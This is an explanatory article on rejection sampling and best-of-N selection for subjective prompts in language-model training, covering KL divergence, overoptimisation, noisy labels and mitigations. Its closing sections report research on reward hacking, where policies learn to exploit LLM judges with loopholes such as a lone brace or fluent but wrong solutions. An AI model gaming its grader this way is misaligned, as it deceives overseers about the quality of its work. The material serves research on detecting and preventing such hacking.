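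A reward model's scores can include a different constant for each prompt, so comparing scores across subjective prompts can eliminate a whole category of responses for reasons unrelated to quality. If those constants had made every letter score 2.5 lower and every limerick 1.5 higher, the best three overall would be two limericks and toast A, and no letter would score above 1.5. Keeping the best response per prompt would still select the same three as before.

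However, that rule keeps the best of four limericks even when all four are bad. The developer could require the winner to beat the prompt's average score by some margin, which uses only score differences within the prompt. But this removes prompts whose four responses scored about the same, whether they were all bad or all excellent.

An LLM judge with a written scale is better suited to setting a minimum standard. *FineInstructions* (2026) kept question-and-answer pairs that a small judge scored at least 4 out of 5, where 1 meant irrelevant and 5 meant that the answer addressed the query without padding, vagueness or repetition. Such a scale can be used to compare a toast with a limerick because both can have the faults it describes. It doesn't distinguish a dull toast from a memorable one, so toast D would probably score 5.

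Meta combined these approaches for Llama 3. After a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, Meta scored the selected responses again. It counted an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if Llama 3, acting as a judge, gave it full marks. Ranking by quarter compares scores across prompts, so it can run into the problem with the letters and limericks. Accepting examples on either score gave some protection, and the two scores often disagreed.

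### How hard N selects

Imagine ranking every toast the policy might write for Maria by the grader's score. Let u be the share of these toasts that a particular toast beats, so that u is close to 1 for the best and 0.5 for one in the middle. For that toast to win best-of-N, the other N − 1 candidates must all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). The toast could have been any of the N candidates, so selection multiplies its probability by

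N · u^(N−1)

With N = 4, the best toasts become four times as likely and those in the middle half as likely. With N = 16, the best become 16 times as likely and those in the middle about 1/2,000 as likely.

The KL divergence from the original policy is the average natural logarithm of this multiplier over the toasts that win. Their average value of ln u is −1/N, so the result is

ln N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

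Researchers often treated this formula as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a policy can give just two answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is very unlikely to write the same response twice, as with a fifty-word toast sampled at a normal temperature.

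| N | KL divergence, at most | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average | Chance of outscoring a new response, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 98% |

The KL column measures how far selection moves the distribution of toasts. For N = 4 the divergence is 0.64, so a typical winning toast is about 1.9 times (exp(0.64)) as likely under best-of-4 as under the original policy. The factor is about 6 for N = 16 and about 24 for N = 64.

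The third column shows how much score the developer gains if the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution. The best of four toasts scores about one standard deviation above the mean on average. Going from 4 to 16 toasts per prompt adds 0.74 standard deviations, but the 48 more needed to reach 64 add less than 0.6, because very high scores are rare.

The gain also depends on how much the candidates' scores vary. Best-of-4 gains about 0.82 points if the toasts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, but only 0.21 if a low temperature reduces the standard deviation to 0.2.

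The last column is N/(N + 1), which Beirami and colleagues proved is the upper limit. A new toast and the N candidates are N + 1 draws from the same policy, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the new toast beats all N candidates one time in N + 1.

All these figures describe the selected responses, which a fine-tuned policy only approximates. The figures also measure the grader's score rather than true quality, which rises more slowly when the grader makes errors and may fall as N grows, as the next section explains.

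### From majority taste to only taste

Selection this strong can turn a modest majority preference into the policy's only style, even if the grader has learned people's preferences perfectly.

Suppose 60% of readers prefer warm toasts and 40% prefer dry ones, and the policy writes both kinds equally often. A reward model that has learned this split scores warm toasts 0.41 higher. If only style affected the score, best-of-N would keep a dry toast only when all N candidates were dry, which has probability 1/2^N. Dry toasts would make up about 6% of the training set with N = 4 and one in 65,536 with N = 16.

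In practice, toasts in the same style also differ in score, so an excellent dry toast can beat an ordinary warm one. Suppose the scores within each style follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.41, equal to the gap between the two styles' mean scores. Dry toasts would then make up 26% of the selected toasts with N = 4, 14% with N = 16 and 8% with N = 64.

Repeating the selection reduces the share of dry toasts further. If fine-tuning makes the policy reproduce the mix in its training set, three rounds with N = 4 reduce the share from 50% to 26%, then 10%, then 3%, even though 40% of readers still prefer dry toasts. The minority's style nearly disappears because the rule keeps only the highest-scoring toast.

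Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can preserve more of the minority's style. Its ideal policy, as Beirami and colleagues write it, is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the original policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and only style affects the score, warm toasts become exp(0.41), or about 1.5, times as common as dry ones. That is a 60/40 split, the same as among the readers. With β at 0.1, warm toasts make up 98%. Developers often use much smaller values. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of open models, gives a β of 0.001 for preference training of the largest one, although the training lasted only 30 steps and probably stopped well short of the ideal policy.

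There is some evidence that post-training narrows writing. Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. The trained models' short stories were less surprising per piece of text than the untrained models' stories, by 7% to 9% in one family and 24% to 25% in the other, as measured by a model from the opposite family. Neither family's training tested rejection sampling, and predictable stories can still differ in style.

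A developer who wants both styles can ask for each separately and keep the best warm toast and the best dry toast. Meta did something related in later rounds for Llama 3, adding instructions that steered the candidates towards a desired tone or format. *GLM-5* instead used responses by expert human writers during reinforcement learning, after finding that training only on model-written responses led to verbose, formulaic text.

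### Compared with reinforcement learning and DPO

Rejection sampling is attractive mainly because the developer can generate responses, score them and train the model in separate steps. In reinforcement learning, these steps have to run together because the policy keeps generating new responses as it changes. With rejection sampling, the developer generates and scores responses once per round, stores the results, and can try several selection rules without generating new responses.

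Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also use stored responses. It trains the policy on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A developer who already has scored candidates can turn them into pairs, such as toast A over toast C. The policy then also learns from toast C, which rejection sampling would discard.

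Rejected responses can be valuable. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software bugs. Training only on successful attempts raised the share of bugs fixed by 2.4 percentage points. The gain was 3.7 points when they also kept the failed attempts and used a language model to find the wrong steps, so that the agent could see those steps but didn't learn to imitate them. This method is hard to apply to toast C, which some readers find too short but which has no wrong step.

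Rejection sampling improves a policy efficiently relative to how much it changes it. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N did at least as well as reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. But large changes require many samples. A divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 candidates per prompt in a single round, while reinforcement learning can move that far in many small steps with a few samples each. Repeated rounds of rejection sampling can also move the policy further than a single round.

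NVIDIA had more success with online preference training than with rejection sampling when it trained Llama-Nemotron. It tried rejection sampling on the middle-sized model, saw no gain and left it out. It later ran two rounds of a method related to DPO, in which the policy wrote new responses and a reward model scored them. This raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a chat test judged by a language model, from 69.1 to 88.1. The comparison isn't fair, though, because NVIDIA tried rejection sampling during a stage devoted mostly to maths, code and science.

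### What laboratories report

Meta's account of Llama 3 is unusually detailed. More recent reports on open models confirm that developers still use graders to select responses to subjective prompts, but omit much of what another developer would need to repeat the work.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the clearest recent case, an NVIDIA model released in June. For each chat prompt, NVIDIA sampled several responses from GLM-5, and a generative reward model picked the best one for supervised fine-tuning. A language model then played the user and continued the conversation, for example by asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. NVIDIA sometimes left weaker replies in the earlier turns and trained only on the last reply, so that the model would learn to answer well after a poor start. The description of the chat data doesn't include the number of responses sampled per prompt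 or the sampling temperature.

Because another company's model wrote the candidates, this is also distillation. The KL formula then measures how far the selected responses are from GLM-5's usual ones, and doesn't limit how much fine-tuning changes NVIDIA's model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports largely the same recipe with newer responses from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models, but doesn't explain how NVIDIA chose among them.

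For Llama-Nemotron, NVIDIA added an editing stage. A model wrote several responses to each of 20,000 chat prompts, a second model suggested improvements, a third made the edits, and a fourth selected the best edited version. The selected response could therefore be better than any of the original candidates. All the chat data made up only 0.12% of the 33 million examples used for fine-tuning.

Other developers describe selection mainly as a filter. *GLM-4.5* (2025) lists four checks on the responses used for fine-tuning: removing repetitive or cut-off text, verifying answers that can be verified, filtering responses to subjective questions with reward models, and checking tool use. It doesn't specify whether the reward models picked the best response to each prompt or removed everything below a threshold. Only a threshold could have removed every response to a prompt. For GLM-5's role-playing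 data, the developers used both automatic and human filtering, and judged qualities such as creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long conversations. They don't give a minimum score or say how they divided the work between people and machines.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rejection sampling to remove visible faults, such as mixed languages and needlessly long reasoning. It leaves matters of taste to reinforcement learning, where the policy writes eight responses to each preference prompt and a generative reward model compares each one with a fixed reference response.

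*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also relies on reinforcement learning for tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek stopped using ordinary reward models for these tasks. It had the policy itself judge responses against rubrics and trained it to judge better, which needed only a small set of human annotations. Supervised fine-tuning still came first, but DeepSeek doesn't explain in its account of this pipeline how it chose the subjective examples for that stage.

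## How many candidates to sample before errors dominate

The gains from larger N in the previous section were gains in the grader's score. Only part of such a gain is real, because each score combines two things:

score = true quality + error

Suppose the scores of Maria's four toasts break down like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Toast | Score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
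| B | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| D | 1.7 | 1.5 | +0.2 |

The grader's errors average zero, so it is neither generous nor harsh overall. But best-of-4 picks toast A, which the grader overrates by 0.8, over toast B, which is the best. A candidate usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the grader overrates it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. A larger N makes both an excellent toast and a large grading error more likely.

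### When errors only slow the gains

If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of a response with a given score has a simple formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When the errors average zero, it is

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

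Suppose the correlation between score and quality is 0.5. The errors then have three times the variance of quality, so only a quarter of any lead in score reflects quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the scores have a standard deviation of 2. The best of 16 candidates scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, or about 3.53 points. About 0.88 points of that lead are quality and 2.65 are error. With a perfect grader, the best of 16 would be 1.77 points above average in quality.

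Quality lags behind the score here, but it never falls, because it is always the same fraction of a lead that keeps growing.

A grader's correlation with quality, ρ, can be estimated from how often it picks the better of two random responses. Under the same assumptions, that probability is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The last three columns give the real gain in quality, measured in standard deviations.

| Picks the better of two | Correlation | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
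|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 78% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.36 | 1.81 |

These accuracies cover most of the range that graders reached on the two-way writing tests described earlier. The 55% grader would need more than a million candidates to match the 78% grader with four, so improving a weak grader helps far more than sampling more candidates. The table probably overstates how well most graders would do, though, because the writing tests used pairs with a clear winner, and responses from a single policy to a single prompt are usually closer in quality.

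### When quality falls

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but real graders may make them more often. Suppose one response in 200 fools the grader into scoring it above every ordinary response, while the correlation for the rest is still 0.5. The effect of increasing N then depends on how good the responses that fool the grader are.

| N | Chance that a fooling response wins | Gain if fooling responses are average | Gain if they are one standard deviation below average |
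|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 8% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 27% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 72% | 0.39 | −0.33 |

In the third column the errors are huge but unrelated to quality, and the gain eventually shrinks back towards zero. In the last column the errors are systematic, because the grader overrates a kind of response that is worse than average. With N = 256, the developer would get a better toast by keeping the first one the policy writes. This is overoptimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking. The flaw would barely affect the score on an ordinary accuracy test, since only about 1% of random pairs contain a response the grader overrates in this way.

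Gao and colleagues think most of the decline in their experiments came from responses unlike those in the grader's training data. For example, the grader may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length.

Khalaf and colleagues state that as N grows, expected quality either keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once. Their claim is too general, because quality can go up and down several times as the score increases. Suppose the lower half of all toasts by score are bad, the next 49% are good, the next 0.99% are bad and the top 0.01% are good. Best-of-N then returns a good toast 90% of the time with N = 4, 6% with N = 500 and 99% with N = 50,000. The claim does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is a reasonable guess for many graders but not guaranteed.

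### Curves measured with a stand-in for people

Tracing these curves with human ratings is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. On most of these labels, they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a smaller model to select responses and the gold model to score the selected ones.

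The gold score rose with N, peaked and then fell. The researchers fitted it with the curve

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence that best-of-N produces, and a and b depend on the grader. The parameter a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly errors take over. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

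With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.3, the curve gives these gains:

| N | d | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 0.77 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b), or about 1.67, which corresponds to roughly 43 candidates. The curve is nearly flat around the peak, so stopping at 16 loses very little and takes a quarter as many candidates as going to 64. But the peak's position depends heavily on the grader. Halving b to 0.15 moves it from 43 candidates to about 180,000, so a value of N that worked well with one grader is a poor guide to the best N for another.

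In the experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

With reinforcement learning, quality also rose and then fell, following the curve R(d) = d(a − b·log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted this curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid overoptimization.

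Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-N experiment with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the graders had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. In their theory, the gain in quality is at most

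σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Gentle selection limits the gain when K is the smaller term, and scarce data limits it when the logarithm is. Beyond that point, selecting harder adds risk without adding any possible benefit.

The measured peaks grew roughly with √(log M) as M rose from 600 to 300,000. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest graders, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under both. If the limit follows √(log M) and constants are ignored, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by about 12%, and doubling it for a grader trained on 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. A developer can't use the formula to choose N, because nobody knows p for a real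 set of prompts.

Only eight of the 128 test prompts were tagged as creative writing. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four prompts, and the scores for the one asking for motivational story topics were furthest from a normal distribution. They had a long tail of poor responses but not of excellent ones, so sampling more candidates for that prompt probably helps less than the formula for a normal distribution predicts.

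Both experiments also replace people with a single model with consistent preferences. They measure how well a small grader copies a large one, but don't account for the large one's mistakes about what people want.

### Noisy labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, studied less consistent labels. Thirteen simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models with various prompts, chose between pairs of a small model's responses to everyday instructions. The researchers then flipped 25% of the labels at random, trained a reward model on them and used it for best-of-N. The win rate against an older OpenAI model rose until about N = 16 and then fell. With no flipped labels, it was still rising at the largest N. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced a decline. Win rates also rose and then fell when crowdworkers supplied the training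 labels and judged the results.

Like the random labels described earlier, random flips shrink a majority without reversing it. Flipping a quarter of the labels turns a 60/40 split into 55/45. A grader with unlimited data would still rank the toasts in the same order. But the flips halve every lead, so the grader needs about four times as many labels to detect each one as reliably. With a fixed number of labels, it learns more accidental patterns, and when N is large, it is more likely to pick a response that benefits from them.

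The results of Aouad and colleagues fit this explanation. In one set of runs, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold model, mostly on close pairs, and the peak still rose with more comparisons in roughly the same way. With noisy labels, a grader needs more comparisons to reach a given quality, but the noise doesn't permanently limit how good it can get.

Rejection sampling also loses some of the gain during fine-tuning. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments with human labels, best-of-N raised the starting model's win rate from 44.3% to 50.7%. Fine-tuning that model on best-of-N winners for other instructions raised it only to 45.7%, so most of the improvement from selection didn't carry over to the fine-tuned policy.

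### Divided readers

Labels for subjective prompts often look noisier than those for factual ones because raters agree less. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, describe 25% noise as the level of disagreement in real annotation. But the rate at which raters disagree differs from the share of labels that are flipped. If every rater independently gets 25% of pairs wrong, any two raters agree on only 62.5% of them. InstructGPT's raters agreed more often than that, and their agreement rate would correspond to a flip rate of about 16%.

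Labels from other groups of raters would be noisier. Dubois and colleagues' crowdworkers matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, which is close to what a 25% flip rate predicts. The seven students who compared short stories had an alpha of 0.07, which would correspond to a flip rate of about 37%, higher than any in the AlpacaFarm experiment. If their disagreement behaved like random flips, the errors of a grader trained on a modest number of their labels would start to dominate at a small N.

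Those conversions assume that each pair has a right answer and that raters who miss it are being careless. The researchers in the story study attributed the disagreement to taste instead. Collecting more labels averages out careless errors, but when readers' tastes differ, it only gives a more precise estimate of how they split.

The best N also depends on whose judgement counts. In the earlier example of warm and dry toasts, the minority's dry style became rarer among the winners as N grew. A user who strongly dislikes warm toasts may be worse off with every increase in N, even while average satisfaction rises. The curves in all these experiments track average quality, so they wouldn't show that user's loss.

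Dubois and colleagues tested variety and noise separately. The win rate did not decline when they used labels from the 13 different annotators without random flips, but it did when they randomly flipped the labels of a single GPT-4 annotator. This suggests random inconsistency does more damage than differences of opinion, at least to the average. However, the annotators poorly represented readers who disagree. Most differed only in the underlying model and prompt format, although the researchers told one to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones.

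An AI labeller's consistency can therefore be an advantage. Dubois and colleagues trained one policy by reinforcement learning on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt and another on the deliberately noisy labels. When people judged the outputs, the first policy had a win rate of 50% and the second 43%. A policy trained on human labels reached 55%, so consistency didn't fully make up for the difference between GPT-4's preferences and people's.

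### What the theorems guarantee

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal policy in true quality, a shortfall they call regret. Regret depends on coverage, which measures how likely the original policy is to write the responses the ideal policy would choose. If the ideal policy chooses evenly among the best 1% of the toasts the original policy might write, the coverage number C is 100. A higher C means good responses are harder to find.

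With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most about

C/N + √(N·ε²)

where ε² is the grader's average squared error on the original policy's responses. The C/N term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an excellent response. The other term grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain one that the grader badly overrates.

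The theorem assumes a small average error but nothing about which responses the errors affect, so it must cover the worst case. Suppose ε is 0.1 and N is 16. The grader could be exactly right about 15 responses in every 16 and overrate the other one by 0.4. Best-of-16 would then have a 64% chance of drawing at least one overrated response. With a larger N, the worst case has rarer and larger errors. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N does lose this much. Quality doesn't have to fall with every grader, though, and it wouldn't if the errors were normally distributed.

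The bound is also why more sampling can't make up for a bad grader. Huang and colleagues show that, for any selection method, the shortfall is at least a quarter of √(C·ε²) in some cases. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to that limit if the original policy is reasonably likely to write each response the ideal policy would choose. Otherwise it can do much worse.

None of this gives a usable N for toasts. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is above 1 for every N, so it rules nothing out on a scale from 0 to 1. The theory also assumes that each response has a single true quality. When readers disagree, that would have to be something like the average reader's opinion.

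*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar framework with a stricter measure of error that gives extra weight to large errors. In the limiting case that corresponds to ordinary best-of-N, only the largest error counts. A developer can estimate the average error from a sample of rated responses, but the largest error is much harder to find.

### Softer selection

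Soft best-of-N, the method that Aminian and colleagues analyse, doesn't always keep the highest-scoring candidate. It picks candidate i with probability

exp(λ·rᵢ) / Σ exp(λ·rⱼ)

where rᵢ is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

| λ | Toast A | Toast B | Toast C | Toast D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 22% | 7% | 30% |
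| 5 | 79% | 4% | under 1% | 18% |

The developer can now increase N without selecting ever more strictly for high scores, because λ limits how much a high score counts. Toast B, which the grader underrates, also has a chance of entering the training set. However, the method will sometimes reject the best toast when the grader has correctly scored it highest. Aminian and colleagues found that softening reduced overoptimisation, especially with a poor grader.

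Khalaf and colleagues propose a related method that keeps the top candidate but draws N from a Poisson distribution, which leaves only one setting to tune. Both papers measure success by a true reward that gives each response one fixed value, so they offer only indirect evidence about readers who disagree.

### Penalties for unusual responses

Ichihara and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of any response that is far from what the original policy usually writes. One version bases the penalty on the response's probability under that policy. Another bases it on the response's average dissimilarity from the other candidates, measured by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The researchers show that a randomised form of the probability penalty amounts to assuming the grader's errors are as harmful as possible within a certain limit, and choosing the policy that does best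 in that case.

The tests of these methods used AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, which consist largely of open-ended requests, so this evidence is more relevant to subjective prompts than most. The penalised methods outperformed many alternatives, but a much simpler length penalty did about as well or better.

Penalising distance from the usual response is questionable in creative writing, however. Toast A could be almost any retirement toast, while toast B contains a joke that the policy might write once in a thousand attempts. A strong penalty would favour A even if the grader had correctly scored B higher. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited the damage but didn't produce a better policy at any given distance from the original.

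### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each candidate with several graders and uses the average score, or a more cautious summary such as the lowest score. This helps less when the graders make the same mistakes.

The earlier grader, with a correlation of 0.5, gained 0.88 standard deviations with N = 16. Averaging four such graders with independent errors would raise the gain to 1.34. If the graders shared half of their error variance, averaging four would give a gain of 1.04, and adding more graders could not raise it above 1.12.

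Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work by Coste and colleagues, who found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation, and by Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. Graders seem likely to share errors on subjective prompts, since they often learn from the same raters or the same kinds of AI judge. For example, the LLM judges mostly disagreed with the experts about play and film scripts, and averaging the judges' scores would have kept the mistake.

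### Pessimistic graders

Pessimistic methods lower a score when there is reason to distrust it. Huang and colleagues' version gives each response a weight of

max(0, (r − t)/β)

where r is the score, β controls the caution and the threshold t makes the weights average one. With β = 0.5, toast A gets a weight of 1.93, D 1.33, B 0.73 and C zero. The method then draws a response using the original, statistical form of rejection sampling, with these weights as the target. However many candidates the developer samples, no response becomes more likely than a fixed limit allows, whereas best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely. Huang and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best possible rate of regret, and that its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

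On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ordinary best-of-N with 8,192 candidates and a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%. The pessimistic method, with β tuned, raised it by 0.9%. With two stronger reward models, the methods raised accuracy by similar amounts, 12% to 13%. The main tests all had checkable answers, and the researchers ran only a preliminary study on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts.

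In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower each response's score according to how unfamiliar the response is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses, then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from the score. The error is larger for responses unlike those the network was trained on.

| Test | Reward model alone: peak, then N = 512 | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
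|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K. But on the other two tests, the best method picked the most familiar-looking response without using the reward model. That can work for problems with one right answer if the policy's mistakes tend to look odd. It's unlikely to work for toasts, where the most familiar response is often full of clichés. Yu and colleagues didn't test any subjective task.

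Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model itself. At each step, their method samples several responses and trains the reward model to lower the score of its top-rated one relative to a reference response. A second part of the loss requires the model to keep predicting the original preference labels, so a response keeps a high score only if the labels support it. On summaries of Reddit posts, the method raised the win rate of best-of-N against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. But summaries depend much less on taste than toasts do. The theoretical guarantee also covers only policies whose responses are well represented in the preference data, and original toasts may not be.

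### Finding the peak

The evidence that repairs work on subjective tasks is weak, so a developer may do better to measure where quality peaks than to rely on one. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm does this for ordinary and soft best-of-N. It uses responses with both grader scores and true-quality scores to search for the setting with the highest expected quality. For toasts, the true-quality scores would have to come from human ratings.

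One pool of responses is enough to estimate best-of-N quality for every N smaller than the pool. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both averaged over all subsets of a pool to do this. Suppose the policy writes 64 toasts and the grader ranks them. Given a random subset of 16, the grader picks the top-ranked toast whenever the subset includes it, which is 25% of the time. It picks the second-ranked toast about 19% of the time, and one of the top ten 96% of the time. People therefore need to rate only about ten toasts to estimate the average quality of the best-of-16 pick for that prompt. Repeating this over a few hundred prompts would show roughly where quality stops rising, at least for the people who did the rating.

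## Faults that pass the grader and build up in the data

If a developer shows the highest-scoring toast to a user but doesn't train on it, a grading error affects only that toast. In rejection sampling, the toast becomes a training example, so the policy writes more toasts like it and the next round of selection starts with more of them.

A fault spreads this way only if the policy sometimes produces it and the grader rewards it. If the grader overrates toasts in Latin, that does no harm as long as the policy never writes one. If the policy often misspells Maria's name but the grader marks misspellings down, best-of-N will usually pick a toast without one, so the fault does little harm.

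### Predicting which fault comes first

In November, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) showed how a developer can measure both halves of this condition before training. The experiments used maths problems with known answers, and an LLM judge decided whether the policy's answer was correct. Such judges have loopholes. Some accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

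For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two rates by the 256 responses in each training step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the number of rewards it would earn per step at the start of training. If the policy produces a pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is about 3.1. A pattern that the policy produces only 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2, so it earns rewards more slowly even though the judge accepts it more often.

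The policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly ever produced these patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 responses). The researchers therefore planted them in its fine-tuning data, where each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They then ran reinforcement learning 36 times against seven judges. Three of those runs were controls with nothing planted. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in six of the 12 runs, and the policy's production rate alone in two.

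Those 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. But Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests with two planted patterns, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. Exposure predicted which pattern was exploited first in all six, but it doesn't predict what happens later. In some runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first one.

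Overall accuracy was a poor guide to which judge the policy would exploit. One judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers than the model it was built from (98% against 93%), but it accepted a lone brace on far more problems (63% against 13%). On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in one. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run didn't help much, because the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later.

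All the exploitation happened on problems that the policy could rarely solve. Reinforcement learning compares each reward with the rewards for other responses to the same prompt, so a trick that works where most honest attempts fail has a large effect on training. Rejection sampling gives every selected response the same weight, but a trick is still more likely to be selected when the other responses are weak. A toast-writing policy would therefore be most at risk on requests it handles badly, such as a toast to someone the user dislikes.

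The faults that matter for subjective prompts are subtler than obviously wrong responses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test bed with more realistic faults. A second judge adds a bonus to the rubric score whenever a response has one chosen feature, such as a certain wording, format or tone, or self-praise. The prompts are general instructions and health questions. Because the researchers chose the bias themselves, they can measure how long the policy takes to learn it.

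### How much a better judge helps

A grader that makes fewer mistakes gives the policy less to exploit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) tested how much this helps by training two small policies on school maths problems against judges of different sizes and families, in 12 pairings. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, so they had to go by how convincing the solution looked. This makes the experiment closer to grading toasts than the previous one was.

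These are some of the results for the smaller policy, before and after 150 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Judge | Answers that were correct | Answers that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Most of the mistakes the grader accepted were fluent solutions with a wrong step. In one, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

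Wang also trained both policies with a reward for answers that were actually correct. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, a gain no judge had produced. The smaller policy had no detectable gain, so its failure to improve with the 7B judge wasn't necessarily due to the judge, although the judging clearly did cause the falls to 2% and 9%.

Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end, with a correlation of −0.69. With so few pairings, the true figure could be between −0.94 and −0.14. Size alone did not explain how much a judge was fooled. By the end, three judges from different families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accepted between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they would have rejected at the start.

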